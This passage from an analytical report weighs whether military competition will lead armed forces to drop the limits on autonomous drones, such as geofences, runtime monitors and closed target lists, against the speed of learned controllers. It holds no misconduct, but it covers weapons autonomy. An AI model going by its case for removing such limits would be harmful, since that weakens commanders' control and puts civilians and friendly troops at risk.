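| Photograph every truck | Depends on the detector | Depends on the whole network |

A designer can combine the approaches by using a specification to govern learned skills and a monitor to check the vehicle's behavior. This keeps the most guarantees while still allowing fast flight through the woods.

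### Will competition remove the boundary?

Those who expect armed forces to give up the boundary argue that a side that waits for confirmation or limits its vehicles to known situations may lose to an enemy whose drones react in milliseconds and whose jammers cut off operators. Bunker and Bunker (2026), in *AI Racing Drone Beats Human Controlled FPV Racing Drones on Aerial Racetrack*, call MonoRace's win an overlooked "AlphaGo moment" for future war, a reference to the program that beat a champion at the board game Go. VLAs are also improving, so their present failure rates are a weak guide to what armed forces will choose in a few years.

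The opposing argument is that commanders need the boundary and that it need not slow a learned controller, because a specification takes effect before launch and a geofence check takes far less time than the vehicle takes to turn. Commanders have to keep their vehicles away from their own troops and fly many of them in the same airspace, and both tasks are harder when the vehicles are unpredictable, whatever the enemy does.

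The available results on speed support the second argument. MonoRace won with a separate position estimate and a known map, and *ImagineUAV*'s conventional planner raised the number of successful flights. The results on unfamiliar situations support the first argument, since Sodre and colleagues' conventional software completed nothing until a neural network helped it interpret the scene. A more direct test would be to fly the same controller under jamming, with and without its limits, and count completed missions and violations. The Orchestrator challenge could provide some of this evidence, but the Pentagon has not yet published the results.

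The list of target classes may be the first part of the modular design that armed forces face pressure to abandon. TiPToP succeeds partly because it uses a vision-language model that can look for any object a person names. A drone with the same ability could search for an unfamiliar vehicle as soon as a commander described it, but with a closed list, the commander would have to wait for an approved update. An armed force could drop the list for that reason and still keep its formulas, planner and hospital fence.
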